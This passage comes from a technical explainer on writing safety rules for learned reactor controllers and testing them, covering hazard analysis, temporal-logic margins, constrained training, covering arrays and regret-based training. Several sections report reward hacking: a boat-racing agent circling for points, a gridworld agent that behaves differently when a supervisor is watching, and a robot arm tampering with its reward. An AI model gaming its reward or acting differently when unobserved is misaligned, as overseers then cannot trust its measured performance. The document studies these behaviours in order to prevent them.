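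The learned controller only partly corrected the drift. Its average error was about 40 times the PID controller's, though still within the 1% that Tunkle and colleagues consider acceptable, and the PID controller had the largest momentary error in the five-hour run. They infer that the learned policy does not work by directly minimising the error, even though it was rewarded for doing that. This looks like a mild case of a learned rule that differs from the intended one. The two rules were nearly equivalent over 200 seconds but diverged over five hours.

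The controller with eight separate commands had the lowest error on both short schedules and the highest on the long one. The simulation treats the core as a single point, so the reward depended only on the drums' combined effect on total power, and the controller could turn drums in opposite directions without lowering its reward. On the steeper schedule it moved the drums about two and a half times as much as the one-command controller did. On the long schedule many of its drums reached the end of their travel, which left few to control the power with. In a real core, opposing movements would also heat one side more than the other, which this simulation cannot represent.

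Tunkle and colleagues trained another controller with a penalty for uneven drum movement, but it still moved the drums unevenly. Judging by its average and total errors, its long run stopped after roughly 1,560 of the 20,000 seconds. The only stated condition for ending a test early was power above 110%, so power probably exceeded that level.

Most of these tests departed from the training conditions by changing the power schedule while keeping the plant the same. Beja-Battais and colleagues describe their benchmark similarly, as a change of conditions within a fixed system. Tunkle and colleagues also disabled a drum at random during the long run, and the controllers that shared a policy compensated by turning the other seven together. In another test, they added random noise to the power readings, and the learned controllers they tried had lower errors than the PID controller as the noise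 increased.

These tests did not resemble the cold start at low flow. The simulated coolant flow was constant, the controller received no temperature or flow readings, and every test schedule began at steady full power. The controller's only objective, in every condition, was to match the requested power. It had no safety rule to learn, so the tests could not reveal a disagreement region for one. The good results show that a network can perform a smooth control task beyond its training range.

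Tunkle and colleagues left accidents out of their study because the reactor has separate emergency rods, but they write that it will be crucial to understand clearly how reinforcement learning behaves during accidents. *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, Michigan Engineering's account of the work, also calls for extensive validation in more realistic conditions before anyone uses the method on a reactor.

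### Keeping a conventional controller in the loop

A learned controller can work alongside a conventional one. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, a PID controller controls a steam generator's outlet temperature, and a learned policy adds a correction to the PID controller's output. The correction is meant to help when the plant changes power quickly, by 9 to 15% a minute.

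The researchers tested two ways the correction could fail. The system performed well under a "no-signal" fault, in which the correction disappears. It performed less well under a "stuck-at" fault, in which the correction freezes at one value and the PID controller has to counteract a constant disturbance. In both cases the PID controller kept the plant stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state.

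The stuck signal is the more relevant of the two faults, because a controller following the wrong rule also keeps sending a wrong signal. But a stuck signal stays constant while the PID controller adapts to it. Neither fault reproduces a learned policy that is still working, which can respond to each change and keep pushing in the wrong direction.

Another option is to use a controller that does not learn. Michigan Engineering's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* describes a model predictive controller for a reactor based on the Holos-Quad design, which Tunkle and colleagues also used. In detailed simulations, it stayed within 0.234% of the target while power changed by 20% a minute. That figure is not directly comparable with Tunkle and colleagues' errors, because the schedules and simulations differ. Engineers write the limits explicitly into such a controller,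 so a reviewer can check whether the 60% rule is included. The controller does not rely on training examples that resemble a new power order, although an error in its model of the plant can still make it choose the wrong action.

The expert is slow, and Tunkle and colleagues argue that its repeated searches are impractical in real time once the model represents how power varies across the core. In the companion paper, Beja-Battais and colleagues start the expert's search from the network's answer, and the expert still makes the decision. With this change, three of their four designs stayed within the limit in every ordinary run and the fourth did so in 99.6% of them, while computing time fell by about 15%. That saving is small compared with using the network alone, which was about 17 times faster than the expert.

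### A first test on a real reactor

In 2026, a team used reinforcement learning under tight restrictions on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Dalton (2026), in *Researchers Achieve Remote, Autonomous Power Control Of Research Reactor In Real Time*, reports that the team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop, then used a reinforcement learning model to make the loop more autonomous. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls the remote, automatic adjustment a first for the United States.

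The American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* describes how computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor to smooth out small fluctuations in power. The computers were linked through a cloud platform in Virginia to a detailed model of PUR-1. According to Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment".

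Those limits make the demonstration reasonable to attempt, but they also restrict what anyone can learn from it about unfamiliar conditions. Smoothing small fluctuations keeps a reactor close to its current state, which is very different from a cold start with too little coolant flowing.

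## Writing the rule the controller must obey

The designers in the reactor example began with a finished rule, but real designers have to derive one from the harm they want to prevent. If they leave something out, the reward and tests based on the rule will probably leave it out too.

### From losses to unsafe actions

Safety engineers call this work *hazard analysis*. The *STPA Handbook* describes one method, system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from harm to the whole system instead of from parts that might break. Analysts first list the *losses*, outcomes that nobody involved will accept. They then list the *hazards*, system states that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A nuclear plant's designers can't control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, so the handbook treats the release as the hazard.

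For the hypothetical reactor, the losses could be injury to people, damage to the fuel and lost power generation. One hazard is fuel hotter than its limit. Another is being unable to supply the requested power, since a controller that never withdrew a rod would keep the fuel cool but be useless. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, an MIT exercise on a chemical reactor, lists two similar hazards, a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product.

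The handbook warns against confusing a hazard with one of its causes, because naming a cause this early makes other causes easy to overlook. The rule "After a pump trip, do not withdraw rods until flow recovers to 60%" has this problem because it covers only low flow that follows a pump trip. Analysts who start from the hazard of overheated fuel ask which commands could overheat it, so they give low flow during a cold start as much weight as low flow after a pump trip.

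Next, analysts identify the contexts in which each command the controller can give leads to a hazard. Context matters because nobody would build a controller that could withdraw rods if doing so were always dangerous. Analysts also ask when it is dangerous to withhold a command, or to give it too early or too late.

| Command | Dangerous to give | Dangerous not to give | Dangerous timing |
|---|---|---|---|
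| Withdraw rods | flow is below 60% (fuel overheats) | flow is normal and operators want more power (lost generation) | before the pumps reach a steady speed (fuel overheats) |
| Insert rods | flow is normal and power is at the requested level (lost generation) | a pump has tripped at full power (fuel overheats) | several minutes after a pump trip (fuel overheats) |

The handbook's remaining category, a command that lasts too long or stops too soon, doesn't apply here because the rods move in fixed steps.

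The intended rule comes from one cell of this table. If a pump trips at full power and the controller holds the rods still, it obeys the rule while the fuel overheats. The designers therefore need another rule for that case, or an automatic shutdown. According to the handbook, analysts should keep an entry even where a backup exists, because the backup may fail.

### Where the rule applies

A specification also needs to state its operating conditions. If the designers had written "during power operation" at the top of the page, the rule would not cover the cold start. For the reactor, the full entry might read:

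The controller must not withdraw control rods while coolant flow is below 60% of normal. This rule applies whenever the controller can move the rods, from cold shutdown to full power, with coolant between 20 and 330 °C and the flow meters in agreement. Outside these conditions, the controller must not withdraw the rods and must hand control to the operators.

The last clause matters when the flow meters disagree, because it is then unclear whether flow is below 60%. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* works through the example of a train door controller, in which every condition can take the value "unknown" as well as values such as "stopped" and "moving".

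"Flow" in the rule could mean the water moving through the pipes or the reading on the meter. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft computer whose software worked as designed but disabled a thruster in mid-air because it had wrongly registered a landing. The reactor's designers should write the rule about the actual flow of water and allow for errors in the meter. If the meter can read 2 points too high, the controller has to wait until the meter shows 62%.

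### The same rule as a formula

As a condition on state and action, the rule is short. For every state s within the operating conditions:

if flow(s) < 60, then π(s) ≠ withdraw

*Signal temporal logic* states rules about measurements that change over time. Let q be the flow as a percentage of normal, and let w be 100 in any minute when the controller withdraws the control rods and 0 otherwise. Over a run from minute 0 to minute 4, the rule is:

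G₍₀,₄₎ (q ≥ 60 ∨ w ≤ 50)

G means "at every moment in this period" and ∨ means "or". The rule therefore requires that at every minute, either flow is at least 60% or the controller is not withdrawing.

The notation also gives each run a *margin*, or robustness, which measures how far the run is from the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the definitions. The margin of q ≥ 60 is q − 60, and the margin of w ≤ 50 is 50 − w. "Or" takes the larger of the two margins, and "at every moment" takes the smallest margin over the period.

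If the pumps speed up during a cold start while the coolant stays below 310 °C, a controller that follows the learned rule withdraws every minute, but one that follows the intended rule waits for 60% flow.

| Minute | Flow (%) | Learned rule | Value | Intended rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | withdraw | −12 | hold | 50 |
| 1 | 53 | withdraw | −7 | hold | 50 |
| 2 | 57 | withdraw | −3 | hold | 50 |
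| 3 | 61 | withdraw | 1 | withdraw | 1 |
| 4 | 66 | withdraw | 6 | withdraw | 6 |
| **Margin** | | | **−12** | | **1** |

In minute 0, for example, the withdrawing controller gets the larger of 48 − 60 = −12 and 50 − 100 = −50. The codes 100 and 50 are arbitrary, but they are large enough that the flow determines the value whenever a controller withdraws in this run.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states a theorem that a run with a positive margin keeps the rule and a run with a negative margin breaks it. If the margin is exactly zero, the run may have kept or broken the rule. The second controller passes narrowly, with a margin of 1. If the meter reads 2 points too high, the withdrawal in minute 3 took place at 59% flow and broke the rule.

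The margin applies only to a single run. At a steady 100% flow, both controllers have a margin of at least 40 whatever they do, so that margin doesn't show how either would handle a cold start. Proving that a controller obeys the rule in every state is a separate and much harder task.

Writing a rule formally does not make it easy to check by eye. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of such formulas would keep a player in a simple capture-the-flag game out of harm and still let it finish its task. Their average accuracy was 45%. They tended to approve the specifications, so they were more accurate on adequate ones than on faulty ones. Reviewers of the reactor rule would benefit from keeping the sentence next to the formula and working through a few runs like the two above, including some that should fail.

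### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

Because the hazard is overheated fuel, the rule could require the outcome that matters, that the fuel never exceed its temperature limit, rather than prohibit an action, as "never withdraw at low flow" does.

The action rule is easy to apply because one reading and one command are enough to decide, before the rods move, whether the command breaks it. But it covers only one way the fuel can overheat. It allows the controller to withdraw rods too far at 61% flow, or to leave them where they are after a pump trip. It also forbids some harmless actions, such as one small withdrawal at 59% flow when the reactor is producing almost no heat.

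An outcome rule covers every route to the outcome it forbids, including routes nobody has thought of. But by the time a sensor shows that the fuel is too hot, the controller has already made its mistake. Applying the rule in advance requires predicting the fuel temperature, so the check is only as accurate as the model that makes the prediction. An outcome rule can also pass a bad decision that happened to end well. In the cold start, the controller might withdraw a few rods at low flow and stop before the fuel reached its limit, but the same decision from a slightly higher power could damage the fuel.

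The designers therefore need both the outcome rule, which states what they care about, and the action rule, which the controller can obey minute by minute.

### When the forbidden action is the safe one

In 1993, two people died in an accident when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw. Its braking systems are dangerous in the air, so the software disabled them until it detected a landing. According to Thomas (2018), it relied on a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and on wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid over water on the runway. The wheel brakes didn't work for 4 seconds and the reverse thrust didn't work for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

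The reactor rule could fail in the same way. Suppose the controller also operates emergency rods, which stop the reaction by dropping into the core. It has to raise them before a start-up so that they are ready to drop, but the pumps may still be running slowly at that point. If the rule covered all rods, it would prevent the controller from raising them, and the plant would begin its start-up without its fastest means of stopping. The designers could add an exception that lets the controller raise the emergency rods at any flow, as long as every control rod is fully inserted.

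Deciding what counts as an exception takes some discipline. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) distinguish a rule that yields to another rule from one that yields to a gain. The flow rule can give way when the reactor must be stopped, because being able to stop it is a safety requirement, but the value of the extra electricity does not justify withdrawing rods at low flow.

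Exceptions also weaken the check. Each one adds an "or" to the formula, and because "or" takes the largest value, an exception can raise a run's margin but never lower it. An exception that is too broad will therefore hide violations. The controller has to learn each exception too, from episodes where it applies and episodes where it almost applies.

### What a penalty is worth

Suppose that withdrawing rods at low flow brings the power closer to the requested level and gains the controller 2 points. Contrary to the original example, the designers charge 50 points only when the simulator registers harm, which happens in 3% of violations. On average, breaking the rule then earns:

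2 − 0.03 × 50 = 0.5

Training will favour breaking the rule if the penalty is below about 67, and obeying it if the penalty is higher. With a penalty of 100, for example, the average is 2 − 0.03 × 100 = −1, so training will favour obeying the rule.

Baum and colleagues argue that a penalty only counts against the gain from breaking a rule, and that training applies it only where it registers a violation. A large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If withdrawing were worth 4 points instead of 2, breaking the rule would again be worthwhile, even with the penalty at 100.

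The average can also hide a pattern. Suppose the simulator registers harm only when the coolant is hotter than 310 °C. A controller that withdraws at low flow only when the coolant is cooler gains 2 points each time and is never penalized, so no penalty is large enough to stop it. This is the same rule the controller learned in the original example, but here it arises because training includes cold starts with the wrong reward.

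The simplest fix is to penalize the violation itself rather than any harm that results. The simulator has exact values for the flow and the command, so it can detect every violation and subtract 48 points for each.

### Constraints in place of penalties

The usual way to keep a safety requirement separate from the reward is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides its reward, each step has a cost c, which for the reactor is 1 if the controller withdraws rods below 60% flow and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that solves:

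maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

where C(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, and κ is the limit the designers set.

Despite its name, this constraint can permit violations. Without discounting, κ = 0.01 allows one violation per 100 episodes, or ten in a single episode out of 1,000. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that industrial processes usually need their limits to hold at every step, during and after training, whereas this formula limits only an average. Setting κ to 0 rules out violations only in the states that training visits, because C(π) weights states as the return does.

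Many algorithms solve the problem by maximising J(π) − λ(C(π) − κ). Training raises the penalty λ while violations exceed κ and lowers it when they fall below. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared this approach with fixed penalties on a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The adjustable penalty came that close at 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. The task was also not a control problem.

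Their argument about accountability applies more directly to a reactor. An inspector can check a limit such as κ = 0, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the specification. In the example above, lowering the penalty from 100 to 50 is enough to make breaking the rule earn more reward than obeying it, yet the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for preferences, such as moving the rods smoothly, and they accept that a constraint satisfied on training data may be violated on new data.

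A penalty can act as a hard limit if training applies it to every violation and sets it lower than any other possible reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control under Physical Constraints* (2025) uses such a penalty for single decisions. However, *CSPO* (2026) notes that very large penalties can make training updates noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious. For example, a reactor controller might learn to hold its rods at 70% flow as well.

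The 60% rule can be enforced more directly by removing "withdraw" from the controller's available actions whenever flow is below 60%. This works because the rule concerns a command and a quantity that the plant measures. The block has to stay in place during operation, since a controller trained with it never had to learn the rule. An outcome rule is harder to enforce this way because it requires predicting the outcome first. The expert program that Beja-Battais and colleagues used makes such a prediction. It penalises the axial offset's average distance from the reference and separately enforces the limit at every step.

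### Rewards with loopholes

The rest of the reward can go wrong too. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course instead of for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where its boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

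*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this problem into a set of tests. Each small grid world has a reward that the agent receives and a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. In one world, the agent receives a punishment for stepping on a certain tile only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward but did poorly on the performance function wherever the two differed. Leike and colleagues expected this because nothing in the algorithms addresses the difference.

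The reactor's designers can borrow the idea by keeping a score that training never uses, such as the margin from the formula above. If the reward rises during training while the margins of test runs fall, the reward probably has a loophole.

More recent work suggests that loopholes remain hard to close. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) ran automated detectors over 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. How often agents exploited the reward depended heavily on how closely it matched the true objective. Countermeasures cut exploitation by at most 54.6% under controlled conditions, and Shihab expects worse results in practice because conditions drift and detectors raise false alarms. The environments were mostly games and simulated robots, so the figures don't carry over to a power plant.

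A loophole can also stay unnoticed for a long time. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that could tamper with its own reward by staying in one small region. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this loophole, and the arm typically discovered it only when its target happened to lie inside that region.

### Whether the list can be complete

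Leike and colleagues say that listing every safety constraint is laborious and brittle. Their example is a robot that carries a box through rooms with vases, furniture and people. *SimHack* (2026), which studies language models, also doubts that developers can fix every loophole in advance. A reactor controller is a much narrower case, with three commands and a short list of sensors. Every flow reading is either below 60% or not, so the rule covers every reading. The *STPA Handbook* claims that its four categories of unsafe action are provably complete.

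Designers can also write the rule as a list of permissions that lets the controller withdraw rods only in conditions someone has examined. If they forget a condition, the plant may generate less electricity, but the fuel won't be damaged. This is a good default for withdrawal but not for every command. After a pump trip at full power, holding the rods still is dangerous, so the controller can't safely default to doing nothing.

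The handbook's claim covers the ways a command can be unsafe, but not the contexts that make it unsafe. The Airbus software also had few commands and few sensors, and its designers knew what a landing was, but they had chosen signs of landing that this particular landing didn't produce.

A specification for a narrow plant can plausibly be complete for the readings and commands it mentions. But checking the document can't establish whether those readings capture everything that makes a command dangerous, because that depends on the plant. Suppose debris blocks the coolant channel around one bundle of fuel. Total flow still reads 98%, so the rule permits withdrawal while that bundle overheats. The outcome rule covers the blocked channel, but the controller can act on it only if a sensor is close enough to detect the heat.

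## Choosing the conditions for training and testing

Even when a rule is complete and its penalty is right, the controller learns it only from episodes where the rule matters. The reactor's designers have to choose those episodes without knowing which narrower rule the controller might learn instead. To do so, they can search the training data for conditions that always occurred together, then create episodes in which they occur separately.

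### Finding and breaking the link

The designers first list the variables that could affect whether a command is safe. The list includes the contexts from the hazard analysis, the power request, and the state of the pumps and valves. It also includes every reading the controller receives, because a network can base its decision on any of them. The designers then divide each variable into a few ranges. The specification sets the dividing line for flow at 60% but gives none for temperature, so suppose they pick 300 °C.

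Next they count how often each combination occurred. A sample of 1,000 minutes from the training log might look like this:

| | Coolant above 300 °C | Coolant 300 °C or cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Flow 60% or more | 580 | 400 |
| Flow below 60% | 20 | 0 |

Low flow never occurred without hot coolant. The correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how closely two variables move together, is only 0.12 here, where 1 would be a perfect match, because the coolant was also hot for most of the time at normal flow. The empty cell for low flow without hot coolant is a better warning sign. If flow and temperature had varied independently, that cell would have contained about 20 × 400 / 1,000 = 8 minutes.

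Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, applies the same count to longer lists. In its example, four tests each set four on/off variables. The variables form six pairs with four combinations each, 24 in all. The tests contain 19 of these, so pair coverage is 19/24 = 0.79. Two of the variables matched each other in every test, so that pair reached only two of its four combinations.

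Kuhn also describes two collections of satellite images for training aircraft detectors. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. Kuhn divided each of 12 image features into three ranges and compared which pairs of ranges appeared in each collection. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern images, while 2% of those in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. This is only one example, and it was explained after the fact, but it fits the reactor case, where more pump trips at full power would never fill the empty cell.

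To cover cool, low-flow conditions, the designers start some episodes with a cold reactor and slow pumps. They also use *fault injection*, which means making simulated equipment fail on purpose. For example, they might trip a pump at low power, or jam a valve half-closed while the coolant is still cool. Several causes are better than one because each produces different signals. If every cool, low-flow episode were a start-up, the controller could learn to recognise start-ups instead of low flow. Some combinations are physically impossible, such as steady full power with coolant at 20 °C. The designers should record why they excluded each one, since someone thinking only about pump trips might wrongly exclude the cold start too.

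The designers then hold some combinations back for testing. Holding back all the cool, low-flow episodes would restore the gap in training, but they can train with slow pumps and tripped pumps and save the jammed valve for the test, or leave temperatures between 240 and 280 °C out of training. A controller that holds the rods in the held-back episodes has probably learned something about flow that isn't tied to particular causes or temperatures. If the controller fails and the designers add the failed episodes to training, they need new ones for the next test.

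### Covering pairs and triples

A realistic list has more than two variables. Suppose the designers have ten, each with two settings: flow, coolant temperature, requested power, pressure, xenon level, starting rod position, fuel age, a flow meter that may read too high, a pump-trip alarm that may be broken, and a rod that may stick. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each may need many simulated hours, so the designers might cover only every combination of settings for each pair of variables, or for each group of three.

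Ten two-valued conditions form 45 pairs with four combinations of settings each, for a total of 180. They also form 120 triples with eight combinations each, for a total of 960. Each run sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 of the pair combinations and 120 of the triple combinations. A set of runs that includes every combination of a given size is a *covering array*. A table in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest array for ten conditions as 6 runs for pairs, 12 for triples and 24 for combinations of four.

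Lawrence and colleagues also give a recipe for the six runs. In run 1, every condition has its first setting. In the other five runs, each condition has its second setting exactly three times, and no two conditions have it in the same three runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, one for each condition. Any two of these choices overlap in at least one run, where both conditions have their second setting. Because the choices differ, each condition also has its second setting in a run where the other has its first. Both have their first setting in run 1, so the six runs cover all four combinations of settings for every pair of conditions.

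The reactor's fault needs three conditions: low flow, cool coolant and a request for more power. Without the request, the controller has no reason to withdraw rods. Here is one way the recipe can set those three:

| Run | Flow | Coolant | Requested power | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | hot | steady | hold |
| 2 | low | cool | steady | hold |
| 3 | low | hot | rising | hold |
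| 4 | low | hot | rising | hold |
| 5 | normal | cool | rising | withdraw (allowed) |
| 6 | normal | cool | steady | hold |

The six runs cover every pair of settings, including low flow with cool coolant in run 2, and the controller passes every run. In run 2, it holds the rods only because there is no demand for more power.

Assigning the conditions to the runs differently might have exposed the fault, but six runs contain at most 6 × 120 = 720 of the 960 combinations of three settings, so any six-run suite misses at least a quarter of them. In the 12-run array, at least one run must have low flow, cool coolant and rising demand together. Even then, the other seven settings could hide the fault. For example, if the rods start that run fully withdrawn, the controller cannot withdraw them any further.

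### How many conditions a failure involves

Whether to test pairs, triples or larger combinations of conditions depends on how many conditions it usually takes to trigger a failure. The best-known evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brings together studies of several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and none of those errors needed more than six conditions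 either.

Testing all pairs was less effective on some software. In the planning program that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 probe, it found over 80% of two classes of planning bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions, though this does not guarantee finding every defect. For autonomous systems, NIST suggests covering combinations of five to seven. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

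The rule may not carry over to neural networks. Much conventional software fails at a condition that a programmer wrote, and people tend to write conditions with only a few variables, whereas a network adds up all its inputs. Suppose each of the ten conditions adds 1 to a sum and the controller wrongly withdraws when the sum exceeds 6.5. The fault then appears only when at least seven conditions hold, so a test suite covering every combination of six could miss it. But a network that relies on one or two strong signals, as the reactor controller does, will fail on small combinations like ordinary software.

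Experiments on other learned systems give mixed support. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the picture in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions. Two models from the Qwen family failed under at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions that each had answered correctly both unaltered and under all 40 single changes. In one case, slight blurring and a few misread characters were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from "black" to "brown". The model had answered that question correctly under every combination at maximum strength, so testing only the most severe conditions would have missed the problem.

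Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests. Pairwise covering arrays found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. The arrays treated the type and strength of each change as four factors, so tests chosen to cover pairs could easily miss a failure that depended on all four. The reactor's designers could likewise first test the combinations where earlier controllers failed.

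Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) report a more encouraging result in *TestifAI*. They trained a predictor on tests with one or two simultaneous changes and used it to estimate a model's accuracy under three or four. Across five image and language tasks, its overall error was below 7%. But the predictor estimates average accuracy, which can be high while individual cases remain vulnerable, and one such case is enough to break a rule that the controller must never break. When Wan and Wang combined changes on questions that the Qwen models had passed under each change alone, fewer than 0.6% of the tests failed, yet more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failing combination.

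All these experiments used models that classify or answer questions, not controllers whose actions change their next inputs. For the reactor, covering triples is a sensible minimum, since 12 runs take little more effort than six. Covering combinations of four would take only 24 runs.

### Randomising episodes and searching by regret

Covering arrays suit testing, where one failure is enough to reveal a fault. Training needs repeated experience, which designers usually provide through *domain randomisation*, drawing the settings of each episode at random from a fixed distribution. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post about language models, recommends adding edge cases on the dimensions that matter and, separately, varying the dimensions that don't. It cites CAD2RL, an early project in which varying the wall textures, lighting and furniture in a flight simulator greatly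 helped the trained network fly in real rooms.

The reactor's rule does not depend on temperature, so training should vary the temperature at low flow. If temperature stays constant there, the controller can't learn that it is irrelevant.

Independent random draws may still produce too few of these episodes. If flow is low in 5% of episodes, the coolant is cool in 40% and demand is rising in 50%, all three coincide in 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1% of episodes. In two of the three maze tasks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, 1% was too little for ordinary training to teach the intended goal. The designers can raise the share directly because they have found the empty cell. If they hadn't found it, they would need a training method that finds difficult episodes automatically.

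Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing episodes by *regret*, the gap between the best return anyone could have earned in an episode and what the controller earned:

regret = best possible return − controller's return

In *minimax-regret* training, an adversary, which is another program, selects the episodes with the highest regret, while training adjusts the controller to make that worst case as small as possible. Some invented returns show why the adversary uses regret instead of looking for low scores:

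| Episode | Best possible return | Controller's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| All pumps fail | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Cold start at low flow | 90 | 40 | 50 |

An adversary that looks for the lowest return would keep choosing the total pump failure, where the controller already does as well as any controller could. If it maximized regret instead, it would choose the cold start, where the controller's return is furthest below the best achievable.

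Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training rules out goal misgeneralisation within the space of episodes the adversary can choose from. If the controller can observe which kind of episode it is in, some policy is optimal in every episode, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every episode, including rare ones, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

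Real adversaries are less thorough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that samples ordinary episodes, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and replays them. They also tested ACCEL, which edits the episodes it has kept as well. In the maze task where the cheese usually sat in the corner, both methods taught the intended goal when 1% of mazes had it elsewhere. ACCEL with exact regret values succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of unusual episodes they tried, down to 0.001%.

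Exact regret is rarely available because calculating it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical substitute for that return is the best one the agent has achieved in that episode. In the task with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance in the episodes that mattered, so the estimated regret for those episodes was too low. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than plain domain randomisation on this task.

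The adversary also can't replay an episode that never arises. When training contained no mazes that separated the two goals, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them. In the reactor, an edit could produce low flow with cool coolant by changing the starting temperature of a pump-trip episode, but not by changing only which pump trips.

### Coverage of neurons

Listing conditions is laborious, so designers might prefer a measure based only on the network. *Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore, is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. It resembles code coverage, with units in place of lines of code.

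Neuron coverage could miss the reactor's fault. One unit might respond to low flow and another to cool coolant. Pump trips would activate the first and normal running the second, so coverage could reach 100% without any test of a cold start.

Neuron coverage has also done badly in experiments. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that raising it produced test suites that detected fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and several refinements with the faults that tests found, and concluded that coverage was a poor indicator of fault detection. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the successes reported in earlier studies mainly to the search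 for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network.

A 2023 version of the measure uses the spread of the units' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this spread can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had therefore proposed counting a test only if it raises the total. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and shuffling one set of images lowered it by up to 10.42%.

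Kim and colleagues also note that most studies have judged coverage measures on adversarial inputs and few have looked at other faults, so some version may still prove useful. Counts of input combinations have done somewhat better. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that these counts correlated with error on ordinary handwritten digits. They are also more practical for the reactor, because the designers can tell from an empty cell which episode to run next, but not from an inactive unit.

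### Patches that teach an exception

Suppose a test exposes the cold-start fault and the designers add a thousand cold starts to training, all with flow below 60%. The controller now holds the rods in all of them. It may have learned the intended rule, or it may have learned to hold the rods if flow is below 60% and either the coolant is hotter than 310 °C or the reactor started within the past hour.

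Both rules fit all the training episodes, but they disagree if a pump trips after a week at low power with the coolant at 295 °C. The patch has narrowed the range of conditions where they disagree, but it has also removed the test that used to reveal the disagreement.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw partial learning of this kind. They tested one agent from each training setting on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese only in certain positions. The range of positions widened as cheese outside the corner became more common in training, or as the training method improved.

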